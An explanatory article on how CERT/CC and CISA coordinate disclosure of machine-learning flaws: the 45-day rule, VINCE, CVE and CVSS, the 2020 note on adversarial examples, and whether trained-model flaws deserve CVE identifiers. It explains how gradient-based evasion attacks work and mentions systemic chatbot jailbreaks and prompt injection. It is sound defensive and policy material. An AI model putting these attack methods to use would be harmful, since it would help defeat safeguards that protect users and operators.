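# How CERT/CC and national incident response teams handle reports of flaws in machine-learning models

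## What do CERT/CC and national response teams do with a vulnerability report?

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a group of security analysts at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. People who find security flaws in software can report them to CERT/CC, for instance when the software's maker does not answer or when a flaw affects many makers. CERT/CC passes the report to the makers (called vendors), gives them time to respond, and often publishes a description of the flaw. Many countries have national response teams that do similar work. Since 2020, some reports have concerned machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The procedure for handling reports is much older and was developed for ordinary software.

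### The teams and their sponsors

A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) receives, reviews and responds to reports of computer security incidents, usually for a defined group such as a company, a university or a region. A national CSIRT does this for a country. CERT/CC explains in *Coordinator*, a page of its online guide to disclosure, that a national CSIRT may sit inside or outside government, but the government must have recognised it as having that responsibility. It often helps coordinate the response to vulnerabilities across the country's critical infrastructure. Beyond that, the teams have little in common. The Australian team AUSCERT calls models of governance "highly varied" in its *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026 White Paper* (2026).

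DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet that November. The university's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* calls CERT/CC the world's first computer security incident response team (CSIRT). According to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since it was founded.

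CERT/CC's money comes from two federal departments. The Defense Department sponsors the SEI as a whole, and the trade reporter Menke described CERT/CC as a Defense Department-funded centre in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (2000). By 2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, was funding the work in Householder's *Designing Vultron* (2022), a CERT/CC report on disclosure cases with several vendors. CERT/CC's public advisories carry the line "Sponsored by CISA".

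The US government also has its own teams. The Department of Homeland Security formed US-CERT in September 2003 as a partnership with the private sector, and CISA now runs its own disclosure programme with help from Idaho National Laboratory. An American who finds a flaw can report it to CERT/CC or to CISA, which funds much of CERT/CC's work.

CERT/CC coordinates disclosure as a third party that neither makes nor runs the faulty product. It relays information between the finder and the vendors and may publish the result. A large vendor often has a product security incident response team (PSIRT), which receives reports about its products and organises the company's response. A regulator can impose duties by law. For example, the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers operating in the European Union to publish disclosure policies, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won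 lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026).

A coordinator can decide whether to publish, but it cannot make a vendor reply, agree that a flaw exists, or fix it. The same is true of CISA when it coordinates. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page cites 6 U.S.C. 659(n), which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security develop policies for coordinating disclosures. That gives the department power over its own procedure but not over a vendor's code.

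### One bug, from report to publication

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling the affected vendors about a flaw privately, giving them time to respond, and then publishing. Householder reduces it to two questions that everyone who knows about the flaw keeps asking: what they should do about it, and who else needs to know and when. The process ends when they have nothing more to do and nobody else needs to know.

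CERT/CC described an ordinary case in *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026). Several archive tools and packaging systems block incoming data from overwriting certain protected files. These programs compare file names byte for byte, so they treat a name spelled with "ß" and the same name spelled with "ss" as different. Apple's file system resolves both spellings to one file, so an attacker can use the other spelling to get past the check and overwrite the protected file.

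Reporters submit such a bug through a web form. They don't need an account and can stay anonymous, though an anonymous reporter may lose touch with the case. CERT/CC then manages the timetable and makes the final decision on what appears on its own site. It tells reporters that they still own the information and can go public at any time. In *Insights into the CVD Process*, Bean (2026) of Idaho National Laboratory writes that CISA's analysts also look for vulnerabilities themselves, by scraping open sources and analysing products, and that they check old cases and existing catalogue entries to make sure a finding is new.

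An analyst then validates the report, which means trying to establish whether it is correct. For the file-name bug, the analyst builds an archive with the variant spelling, unpacks it on a Mac with a given version of the tool, and checks whether the protected file has changed. This test is short, and anyone who repeats it should get the same result. Many reports are worse than this one, and CERT/CC warns in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* that some leave out so much that nobody can reproduce the problem.

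CERT/CC may decline a valid report because the flaw is not severe enough or because it lacks staff time. It also considers whether its involvement would add anything. According to *Vulnerability Coordination Decisions*, CERT/CC uses a written scheme to make two decisions in each case: whether to take it on and, later, whether to publish, which is a yes-or-no choice. When it declines a case, it still advises the reporter to contact the vendor directly before going public.

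If CERT/CC accepts the case, it has to find the vendors. In *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator*, CERT/CC distinguishes two kinds of supply chain. In a vertical chain, such as that of a shared software library, one vendor writes the fix and others then update their products. In a horizontal chain, many vendors must each change their own product. The file-name bug is closer to the horizontal kind, since each tool compares names itself.

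Reaching the right person can be the hardest part of reporting a flaw, even when the recipient is a public body. Help Net Security reports that Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found CISA's cloud keys in a public code repository in 2026. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem when a journalist called. The agency later conceded that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

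CERT/CC asks each vendor it reaches whether the vulnerability is real, and if not, why not. It also asks whether a recent or upcoming release already addresses the problem, when a fix might be ready if not, and whether the vendor needs more information. While the vendor works, CERT/CC can help develop and test a patch, and it warns downstream vendors whose products contain the faulty part. If the vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC still tries to alert the downstream vendors, sends a reminder and publishes.

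CERT/CC usually shares a draft advisory with the vendor and the reporter for comment one to two weeks before the publication date. On that date, CERT/CC, the vendor and the reporter may each publish an advisory. In the file-name case, several vendors had issued patches.

### The 45 days

By default, CERT/CC discloses a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. The rule took effect on 9 October 2000, and the opening of the current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* repeats the 2000 text almost word for word.

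CERT/CC will probably publish earlier than usual if a flaw is being actively exploited or poses an especially serious threat. It will publish later if the flaw requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. Trivial threats can also change the date, and CERT/CC negotiates other dates with vendors when necessary. It may also decide not to publish at all. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range across the field and recommends treating any declared deadline as the start of a negotiation.

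CERT/CC chose 45 days as a compromise. It thinks this is already tight for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help. It also refuses to wait indefinitely for a fix, because in its experience researchers who see no responsible way to publish release the details themselves to force the vendor to act.

CERT/CC is less consistent about when the disclosure period starts than about how long it lasts. Its policy counts from the initial report, while its guidance for reporters and vendors counts from its first attempt to contact the vendor. These dates can be further apart when several vendors are involved. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes inputs that led chatbots to produce content their developers' safeguards should block. CERT/CC notified five of the seven listed vendors 50 days before publication, Meta 38 days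 before, and X only 17 days before.

### VINCE, notes and numbers

Since 2020 CERT/CC has run its cases on a web platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Before that, a coordinator had to relay messages between parties one at a time. In VINCE the vendors and the reporter can discuss the case in one place. CERT/CC says this speeds up multi-vendor cases and reduces the coordinator's moderating work. Vendors need an account to see the reports that CERT/CC shares there.

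CISA sponsored VINCE and used it for its own cases until September 2026. On 17 September it opened a successor, VINCE-NT, which its own disclosure team owns and manages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). The reporter's choice of portal now determines which organisation handles the case. People can still contact the SEI and use the old portal. But after 17 November 2026, a report meant for CISA must go through VINCE-NT, according to the notice *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* (2026) on CERT/CC's site.

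CERT/CC publishes its advisories as vulnerability notes, each with a number beginning with VU#. A note describes the flaw, its impact and any remedy, and credits the reporter unless the reporter objects. It also lists each vendor as affected, not affected or unknown. Vendors enter their own status in VINCE and can add a statement, which CERT/CC prints verbatim even when it disagrees.

A vendor's status label in a CERT/CC note records the vendor's position, not the result of a test. In the 2025 jailbreak note, CERT/CC's description includes DeepSeek among the services on which both jailbreaks worked, yet DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak is "Not Affected". The company's statement says it saw a traditional jailbreak and no "architectural-level vulnerability". The other six listed vendors sent no statement, and their status is "Unknown".

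A flaw carries two further labels after publication. The first is a CVE identifier, its number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which lets patches, news stories and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the programme, which began in 1999, under a contract with CISA that almost lapsed in April 2025, as Nextgov reported in *CISA officials commit to supporting top vulnerability cataloging program* (2025). IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) put the year's count at more than 67,000 by mid-September 2026, with a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year.

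Only authorised bodies, the CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign these numbers. Many vendors are numbering authorities for their own products, and CERT/CC prefers to let them assign the numbers. CERT/CC assigns a number itself when no affected vendor is an authority, when a vendor that is one declines or is unable to, or when a case involves several vendors and it is unclear who is responsible for assigning it. A flaw can therefore still enter the catalogue if a vendor refuses to assign it a number.

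The other label is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers set questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, what access they need and how much the attack would damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A formula turns the answers into a number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) long added scores to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. The security company Black Duck reports in *NVD Changes 2026* (2026) that in April 2026 NIST limited this mainly to flaws that attackers already exploit and to software that the federal government uses or classes as critical. More of the scoring is now left to whoever files the record.

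### What the process takes for granted

The file-name bug passes through all this without much trouble because it fits five assumptions:

1. There is an identifiable vendor, someone CERT/CC can write to who controls the product.
2. The product has fixed versions. A release stays as it was when it shipped, so "this version is affected" remains true and the next release can count as the cure.
3. A test is repeatable. The analyst, the vendor and the reporter can all follow the same steps and see the same result.
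4. A patch is possible. CERT/CC describes the goal of coordination as producing one.
5. The flaw breaks a stated security policy. In the example the tool's own list of protected files is the policy, and the attacker's file gets around it.

A report can more easily do without a written security policy or a patch than without repeatable behaviour. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit" security policy, so breaking an unwritten rule can be enough. It also accepts remedies other than a patch, and will publish even when there is no remedy. CERT/CC's list of reasons why reporters and vendors disagree starts with whether anyone can reproduce the behaviour, followed by whether it matters for security.

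Reports about AI systems come in three main kinds. The first is a conventional software bug, which is a defect in the code around a model, such as one that lets a model file run hidden commands when a program loads it. These bugs fit the five assumptions as well as bugs in other software do, because the developer can change the code and release a new version.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that an application acts against its owner's or user's wishes. It often clearly violates policy, as when an email assistant forwards private messages to a stranger. Testing for it is less reliable because the same input can produce different responses. The fix may be up to the application's developer, the model's developer or both. It is also unclear whether the flaw can be patched, because a developer can limit what the application may do without removing the model's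 tendency to follow the planted instructions.

A model-behaviour flaw is an unwanted output or decision that comes from what the model has learned, not from a faulty line of code. It can call all five assumptions into question at once. Many companies' models may share the weakness, so there may be no single vendor to contact. A company can change a hosted model without issuing a new version number, and a test that worked one day may fail the next because of such a change or by chance. Retraining or an added filter may make the behaviour rarer without removing it. The policy is often the least settled part, since people disagree about which outputs breach security and which are merely bad, and so about whether to call the flaw a "vulnerability". In the 2025 jailbreak note, the "Solution" entry gives no patch or version number, only a statement that vendors had "altered services to prevent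 the jailbreak".

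## Why did CERT/CC publish a vulnerability note about machine learning itself in 2020?

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163, *Machine learning classifiers trained via gradient descent are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification attack*. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Gradient descent is a common way to train neural networks, models used for tasks such as recognising images and speech. The note therefore covers every product that contains a network trained this way. CERT/CC called the flaw "a vulnerability in the algorithm".

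Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright wrote the note, which did not come out of the usual exchange between a reporter and a vendor. Its acknowledgements credit two surveys of existing research and no reporter. The weakness was already public. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) dates the first academic warnings to 2004.

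CERT/CC gave no reason in the note for publishing it. Three of its authors came close to giving one later that year in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), a paper on whether machine-learning flaws should get CVE identifiers. They wrote that researchers knew these flaws well but had no clear line of communication to the people who deploy and manage the systems. The note's most likely purpose was to put an old research finding where security staff would see it.

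### The formal definition

CERT/CC's definition starts with how a developer trains a classifier. The developer wants the parameters that make the model's average error as small as possible:

θ* = the θ that minimises E[L(f(θ, x), y)]

- x is the feature vector, a list of numbers describing an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph.
- y is the label that belongs to that input.
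- θ is the list of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.
- f(θ, x) is the model's output for input x when its parameters are θ.
- L is the loss function, which gives a larger number the worse the output fits the label. CERT/CC's example is cross-entropy loss, which equals −log p when the model gives the correct label probability p.
- E is the expected value, here the average loss over the inputs and labels that the model may meet.
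- θ* is the parameter setting with the smallest expected loss.

Finding θ* for a neural network often takes too much computation, so developers use an approximation. In stochastic gradient descent, the computer takes a few training examples and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The result is θ̂, which CERT/CC calls "good enough". The fitted network is f(θ̂, ·), where the dot stands for any input.

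CERT/CC then defines the vulnerability. Take an input x to which the fitted network gives the label y. An attacker can find a second input x′ that meets two conditions:

‖x − x′‖ < ε, and f(θ̂, x′) has the label y′, where y′ ≠ y

The double bars stand for the distance between the two inputs, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that distance. The wrong label y′ can be any label the attacker chooses. An input such as x′ is called an adversarial example. CERT/CC doesn't specify how to measure the distance. Some researchers add up the changes to all the numbers in x, and others look only at the largest single change.

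### How small changes add up

A simple hypothetical classifier shows why such inputs exist. It takes 1,000 numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "something else". One photograph scores 0.4, so the classifier labels it a stop sign.

The attacker changes each number by 0.05, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but all 1,000 together lower it by 0.5. The score falls from 0.4 to −0.1, which flips the label.

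Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.0005 × √1,000, or 0.016, which is about one twenty-fifth of the margin. A developer who tested this classifier with random noise would conclude that it was very stable. With 10,000 inputs instead of 1,000, and weights of the same size, the attacker could get the same shift of 0.5 by changing each number by only 0.005.

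A neural network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum near a given input, so the attacker can calculate how the network's score responds to each number in the input and use those responses in place of the weights. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) describes the standard procedure. The attacker starts from a real input, moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the score for its current label, and repeats until the label changes.

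This procedure can be confused with training because both use gradient descent. The attacker adjusts the input while the model's parameters stay fixed, whereas a developer training the model adjusts the parameters using a fixed set of examples.

An attacker who can't see the model's parameters can sometimes succeed by training a substitute model, finding adversarial examples for it and sending them to the real target. Han and Rubinstein cite earlier work in which, in one instance, more than 80% of the inputs made this way fooled the target. According to CERT/CC, known attacks took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time, and more access to the system generally made them easier.

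### The note's three examples

The first of CERT/CC's three examples is speech recognition. An attacker who can choose the audio clip can make the software transcribe it as any text they want.

In the second, an attacker wears specially made eyeglass frames or alters the source photograph so that a face recognition system misidentifies the person as someone the attacker chooses. The attack works across many photographs and in different lighting.

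The third example is Tesla's Autopilot. In March 2019 researchers showed on a closed course that stickers on the road could make the car change lanes. In January 2020 other researchers got similar results with images from a projector, which a drone could carry.

The glasses and stickers fit the formal definition poorly. They change a small part of the scene by a lot, whereas researchers who use a limit such as ε usually study slight changes to the whole input. Spring and colleagues acknowledged that researchers favour small-change limits partly because the mathematics is manageable, and that real attackers have little reason to respect them. For example, an attacker who can write to a file can usually change all of it.

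Laboratory demonstrations can also overstate the danger. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that published attacks on machine learning tend to ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access, noisy data transmission and redundant sensors. The face example accounts for one such obstacle, varied lighting. The Tesla test on a closed course shows that the car could be misled, but not how often an attacker would succeed in traffic.

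### CERT/CC's advice

CERT/CC wrote that it was "currently unaware of a specific practical solution", but it recommended that developers use two general measures, adversarial training and defence in depth.

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. For each training example, the computer searches for a small change δ that raises the loss as much as possible, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed example. In symbols, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

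E[max L(f(θ, x + δ), y)], where the maximum is over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the stop-sign illustration, the sizes of the weights add up to 10, so changing every input by 0.05 can lower the score by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Adversarial training would push the model towards larger margins or smaller weights. If the total fell to 6 and the margin stayed at 0.4, the score could drop by at most 0.3, too little to change the label. However, smaller weights can make the model less accurate on ordinary photographs, because it makes less use of weak clues that may help to classify them.

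CERT/CC called adversarial training the only well-tested defence for a model that must accept hostile input. It said the method makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee safety. It also advised developers to test their models against known attacks and named three free software libraries of such attacks: Cleverhans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit.

Defence in depth means adding other protections around the model so that one wrong label doesn't cause harm by itself. Spring and colleagues list several places to add them, including the sensor, the software that filters the input and the software that acts on the output. CERT/CC considered this especially important for security tools such as malware detectors, because attackers routinely send them hostile input.

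According to CERT/CC, two other kinds of defence do not work against an attacker who knows about them. Some developers process the input before it reaches the model, for example by smoothing an image. Others hide the gradient, which an attacker uses to choose the direction of each step.

### Is gradient descent the cause?

CERT/CC wrote that the vulnerability "results from using gradient descent", but this is probably wrong, because attackers can also fool models trained without it. Han and Rubinstein list decision trees and nearest-neighbour models among the models that earlier researchers had fooled. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. A nearest-neighbour model stores its training examples and gives a new input the most common label among the closest examples, so it has no parameters for gradient descent to adjust.

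The same problem still appears in seminar slides from CySER (2026), which show adversarial examples for handwritten digits. The examples use a decision tree as well as random forest and AdaBoost, which each combine many simple models. The training set had 60,000 images, each described by 784 numbers.

The stop-sign illustration points to a better explanation. The attack works when a model has many inputs that each slightly influence the score and an attacker can change them all at once, whatever method the developer used to find the weights. The training method can still affect how easy the attack is, because it affects which weights the model ends up with.

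Han and Rubinstein found that a model's design can greatly affect how easily it is attacked. They attacked support vector machines, which classify an input by comparing it with selected training examples, on two sets of handwritten digits and one set of emails. One setting controls how close an input must be to a training example for that example to affect the result. When they made this range narrow enough, the attack succeeded much less often, with no loss of accuracy. In a small demonstration, two models both classified every test example correctly, but the attack easily reached the boundary between labels in one and stalled or moved in the wrong direction in the other.

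This doesn't prove that the second model was safe. The narrower range created flat regions where the gradient was almost zero, so the attacker's procedure had no direction to follow, but a different search might still have found adversarial examples. Han and Rubinstein designed another attack that worked better against models with more than two labels. CERT/CC's warning about hidden gradients also applies to this kind of defence.

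CERT/CC wrote that other kinds of machine-learning system can also fail, but it limited the note to networks trained by gradient descent. The claim that these networks are vulnerable holds up much better than the claim that gradient descent is the cause. A buyer who took the note's title literally might choose a product built on decision trees and assume it was immune.

### Can an attacker always succeed?

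According to CERT/CC, an adversary who can interact with this type of model can "always" fool it. Whether that is true depends on ε, and the formal definition requires only that the change be smaller than "some arbitrary" ε. If this means the attacker may choose a large ε, the claim is almost trivial, because x′ could be a photograph of something else. If it means the attack works for every ε, however small, the claim is false for ordinary networks, because their scores change continuously with the input. Unless two labels are exactly tied, a small enough change to the input cannot alter the label.

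Certified robustness means calculating such a distance and proving that no change within it alters the label. This is easy for the stop-sign classifier. If no input changes by more than ε, the score can fall by at most 10ε, so a margin of 0.4 is safe whenever ε is below 0.04. For example, when ε is 0.03, the score stays at 0.1 or higher whatever the attacker does. The proof doesn't cover the attack above, where ε was 0.05.

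A computer can calculate a range for each number in a neural network's input and carry these ranges through the network layer by layer. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label. The ranges tend to widen with each layer, so in a large network this method may fail to certify stable predictions.

Another method, randomised smoothing, scales better. The computer adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has probability at least p, where p is more than one half, the label is certain to stay the same within a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) of the input. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The computer estimates p from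 a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is about 0.32. This method measures distance as the square root of the sum of squared changes, so changing 1,000 inputs by 0.05 each gives a distance of about 1.58, roughly five times the certified limit. The guarantee would still hold within that limit, but it would not cover the attack in the illustration.

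"Always" is therefore too strong as a mathematical claim, since developers can train networks with gradient descent and then certify their predictions. It is more reasonable as practical advice, because a certificate covers only a particular input and a particular kind of change, and an attacker using printed glasses or road stickers doesn't have to stay within those limits.

### CWE-1039 and the state of defences in 2026

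The security field had catalogued this problem two years before CERT/CC's note. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE also runs, lists general kinds of mistake rather than the individual flaws listed in CVE. Its entry *CWE-1039*, which first appeared in March 2018, covers automated recognition that fails to detect or handle inputs altered so that it misidentifies them.

MITRE attributes the weakness to too little training data and inadequate testing, which suggests that a careful developer could avoid it. CERT/CC instead treated it as a property of the standard method that nobody knew how to remove. The illustration supports CERT/CC's view, because training on more ordinary photographs would not necessarily change the weights in a way that stops the attack.

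In April 2025 MITRE renamed the entry and rewrote much of it. The entry now covers chatbots and gives jailbreaks as an example. It describes them as "better known as prompt injection attacks", which merges two problems that differ in whose rules the attacker breaks. MITRE updated the entry again in April 2026, but it is still broad and has no more specific entries beneath it. MITRE says this may reflect a lack of research into classifying such weaknesses, and that the entry may be in the wrong place in its hierarchy.

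The defences in the 2026 version include adversarial training, combining several models, removing less relevant weights, and passing uncertain cases to a person. MITRE offers these as possible ways to reduce the problem and identifies none as a complete fix. Developers have more options than CERT/CC listed in 2020, and certification gives them firm guarantees against small changes, but there is still no general defence against every change an attacker might make.

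Some of MITRE's suggestions are doubtful. It recommends transforming inputs before they reach the model, which CERT/CC had said fails against an informed attacker. It also recommends defensive distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another. Han and Rubinstein reported in 2017 that other researchers had already shown distillation ineffective. A developer who picked only these two could have little protection against a determined attacker.

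CVE records show how rarely vendors have used the entry for the problem that CERT/CC described. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three flaws under it:

| Product | Year | Flaw | Severity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco products that use the Snort detection engine | 2023 | Crafted network traffic gets past inspection | 5.8 |
| Microsoft Windows Hello | 2025 | An attacker with local access can fool the sign-in system | 5.1 |
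| AiDex | 2025 | A logged-in user can get other users' credentials through a chatbot | 9.3 |

Only the Windows Hello flaw closely resembles the adversarial examples in CERT/CC's note. The Cisco flaw is recorded as a fault in the code that handles a file-transfer protocol, with no mention of machine learning. The AiDex flaw came from misuse of a chatbot's prompts, and the company fixed it in version 1.7. All three records list a vendor and the affected products, which CERT/CC could not do for gradient descent.

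### A note without vendors

CERT/CC did not notify or list any vendors, explaining that the note was "generic" and described no specific instance of the problem. It would have struggled to draw up a list because developers seldom disclose which algorithms they use, and Spring and colleagues confirmed that no register linked algorithms to products. The usual 45-day wait before publication had no purpose, since there was no vendor to wait for and nothing secret to protect. CERT/CC gives 19 March 2020 as both the date the problem became public and the date of the note, although researchers had been publishing on the problem for years.

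The note's severity score is 0 out of 10 because nobody answered the scoring questions. The vector, the string that records the analyst's answers, contains only dashes for the base score. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists the 0 without explanation beside scores of 7.1, 7.7 and 7.8 for other notes from the same weeks, so it looks like a judgement that the flaw is harmless. CERT/CC also lists a 0 for an earlier note on a failure of memory protection in a compiler. When three of the machine-learning note's authors later tried to score it with colleagues, they got 10.0, and they doubted that figure too.

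There is little evidence of how security practitioners received the note. In October 2020, Microsoft cited it as the first of its kind and as a sign that attacks on machine learning deserved attention now. Microsoft was promoting the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a new catalogue of such attacks built with MITRE and other organisations, with advice from SEI researchers. The note gave Microsoft an example from an organisation whose warnings security analysts already read.

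Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. It reported that security analysts generally regarded the risk as a future one. The survey supports the view that the research had not reached many of the people responsible for security. It measured only how well prepared the businesses were, so it can't show whether the note changed anyone's mind. Within CERT/CC, several analysts thought the problem belonged in CWE as a type of weakness.

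An administrator can use an ordinary note to find out which product to update. With this one, they could only check whether they used such a model, ask who could send it input and decide how much to rely on its answers. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a working paper hosted by Stanford University, similarly argues that too many organisations adopt these systems without knowing their weaknesses and that disclosure can make them more aware. CSET recommends that people who disclose flaws try harder to include working attacks. CERT/CC pointed to attack libraries, which developers can use to test a model, but an organisation that had bought a closed product would often have had to ask its supplier to do the testing.

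## Is a flaw in a trained model a vulnerability?

Under CERT/CC's definition, a flaw in a trained model can be a vulnerability, because the definition doesn't require a mistake in the code. It is harder to say whether such a flaw should get a CVE identifier. In their 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues imagined that the CVE Program had started assigning identifiers to machine-learning flaws, and considered how these would be handled at each stage of vulnerability management. They looked first at flaws in training algorithms and then at flaws in trained models, the files of parameters that training produces.

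### When nobody has written the policy down

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as something that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. It can arise from a coding error, a design decision, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in the surroundings. Householder gives the example that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes existed. Spring and colleagues similarly argue that stickers on stop signs were not a vulnerability in any model before self-driving cars existed. A model can therefore become vulnerable when someone puts it to a new use, even if the model itself has not changed.

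An unwritten policy causes little trouble when everyone agrees what the product is for, such as a malware detector that shouldn't let an attacker's malware through. It causes more trouble when people expect the model to make mistakes. Spring and colleagues suggest that the acceptable error rate could serve as the policy, and an attacker would violate that policy by supplying inputs that are normally rare. They add that security analysts can find statistical policies hard to reason about.

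A hypothetical spam filter receives 10,000 spam messages a day and misses 2% of them. Its owner accepts a miss rate of up to 3%. A spammer then finds a way to get all 50 of his daily messages through. The filter now misses those 50 and about 199 of the other 9,950, for a total of 249, or about 2.5%. This violates a policy that no sender can get through at will, but not a policy that only limits the overall miss rate to 3%. An analyst has to choose between these policies, and CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability doesn't help with the choice.

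In the 2025 jailbreak case, DeepSeek replied that it saw no "architectural-level vulnerability". That doesn't settle the matter under this definition either, because a behaviour can be a vulnerability without any fault in the architecture. The answer depends on whether a chatbot that produces forbidden content breaks a security policy or only a content policy.

Spring and colleagues left fairness and similar qualities out of their paper because people don't usually treat them as security questions.

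### A CVE identifier for an algorithm

Giving a flaw a CVE identifier can create a duty to patch it. When US government rules require agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Commercial scanning tools also look for flaws by identifier.

Spring and colleagues took their stages from a list of services published by FIRST, a global association of response teams. Their main example was CERT/CC's note on gradient descent.

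"On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems" (2020) considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning were given CVE IDs. It expects discovery, the first stage of vulnerability management, to change little, except that many more people would count as vulnerability researchers. One widely followed list already had more than 1,900 papers on attacks against machine learning since 2014. Two algorithms with the same type of flaw would get separate CVE IDs, just as two web browsers do.

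Analysts would need new skills to sort the reports at intake. Spring and colleagues thought a specialised CSIRT for open-source machine learning could help, like the ones that exist for industrial control systems. Setting priorities would be harder to hand over to such a team, because CVSS scores are based on the "reasonable worst case" and developers can use the same algorithm in a photo album and in a car. Spring and colleagues took the Tesla lane change as the worst case and reached a score of 10.0, because the attack could work over a network, without an account or any action by the victim, and crash the car. Any algorithm with one dangerous use could get a similar score, which would make the scores useless for ranking algorithms.

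The third stage is analysis, in which a security team works out whether it has the affected product and what it can do about the flaw. Organisations already struggle to track which software libraries their products contain, and tracking algorithms would be harder. Vendors might also refuse to name their algorithms, claiming that the choice is a trade secret. Spring and colleagues knew of no public discussion of how to build a system that shields the algorithm from an attacker.

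The identifier would solve neither of the main coordination problems. The researchers who found the weakness would wonder why it was getting a number years later, and CERT/CC still wouldn't know which vendors to contact. The paper's only hope for the identifier was that it might start a conversation between the two fields.

Academic researchers on machine-learning attacks usually publish without warning anyone, which the paper calls a "zero notification paradigm", while most security researchers warn the vendor first. The paper expects these customs to conflict at the disclosure stage but does not predict which will win.

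In the last stage, response, security teams find vulnerable systems largely by scanning for product versions, but a simple scan is unlikely to reveal how a model was trained. The identifiers might therefore have no effect, because nobody could match them to systems. Or a team might learn which systems were vulnerable but have no fix to apply. Spring and colleagues thought a more moderate outcome was possible, in which owners discover that they rely on more vulnerable systems than they had realised and reconsider whether they need them or how they protect them.

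They then checked the gradient-descent note against the CVE rules of the time and concluded that it qualified for an identifier. It would get only one, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. CVE-2004-2761 was a precedent. It covers MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files, because attackers can make two different files with the same fingerprint. But MD5 has a published standard and a body responsible for it, whereas nobody is responsible for gradient descent.

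Some CERT/CC analysts preferred to list the problem as a type of weakness in CWE, partly because this flaw had no owner. They also pointed out that attackers have much more control over the input of some trained models than others, so a product may contain a flawed model without being open to attack. Finally, many organisations require staff to promptly fix every flaw with a CVE identifier, and this one had no fix. The choice between "vulnerability" and "weakness" therefore affects how organisations must respond, because a CWE entry doesn't normally start a deadline. The paper left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

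### A CVE identifier for a trained model

A trained model looks more like an ordinary product, since it is a file with a version and may stay in use for years. Spring and colleagues used the example of a pattern that other researchers had printed on a T-shirt. The pattern hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two programs that detect people in images. They imagined an identifier, "CVE-tee", for the downloadable versions of both programs that developers had trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs.

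This made the advice at the response stage more useful. If the CVE number were assigned to the algorithm, CERT/CC could give only general suggestions. For CVE-tee, it could suggest that a site require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools a heat sensor is harder to make than a printed shirt.

Treating flaws in trained models as vulnerabilities would make intake worse. At the time, an attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat any of them, so every released model would carry an open CVE identifier. The paper suggests that this might serve as a fair warning. Most of the flaws would also score above 9.0, which counts as critical. The paper predicts no more than several hundred new identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019, but this seems to assume that many copies of a model would share an identifier.

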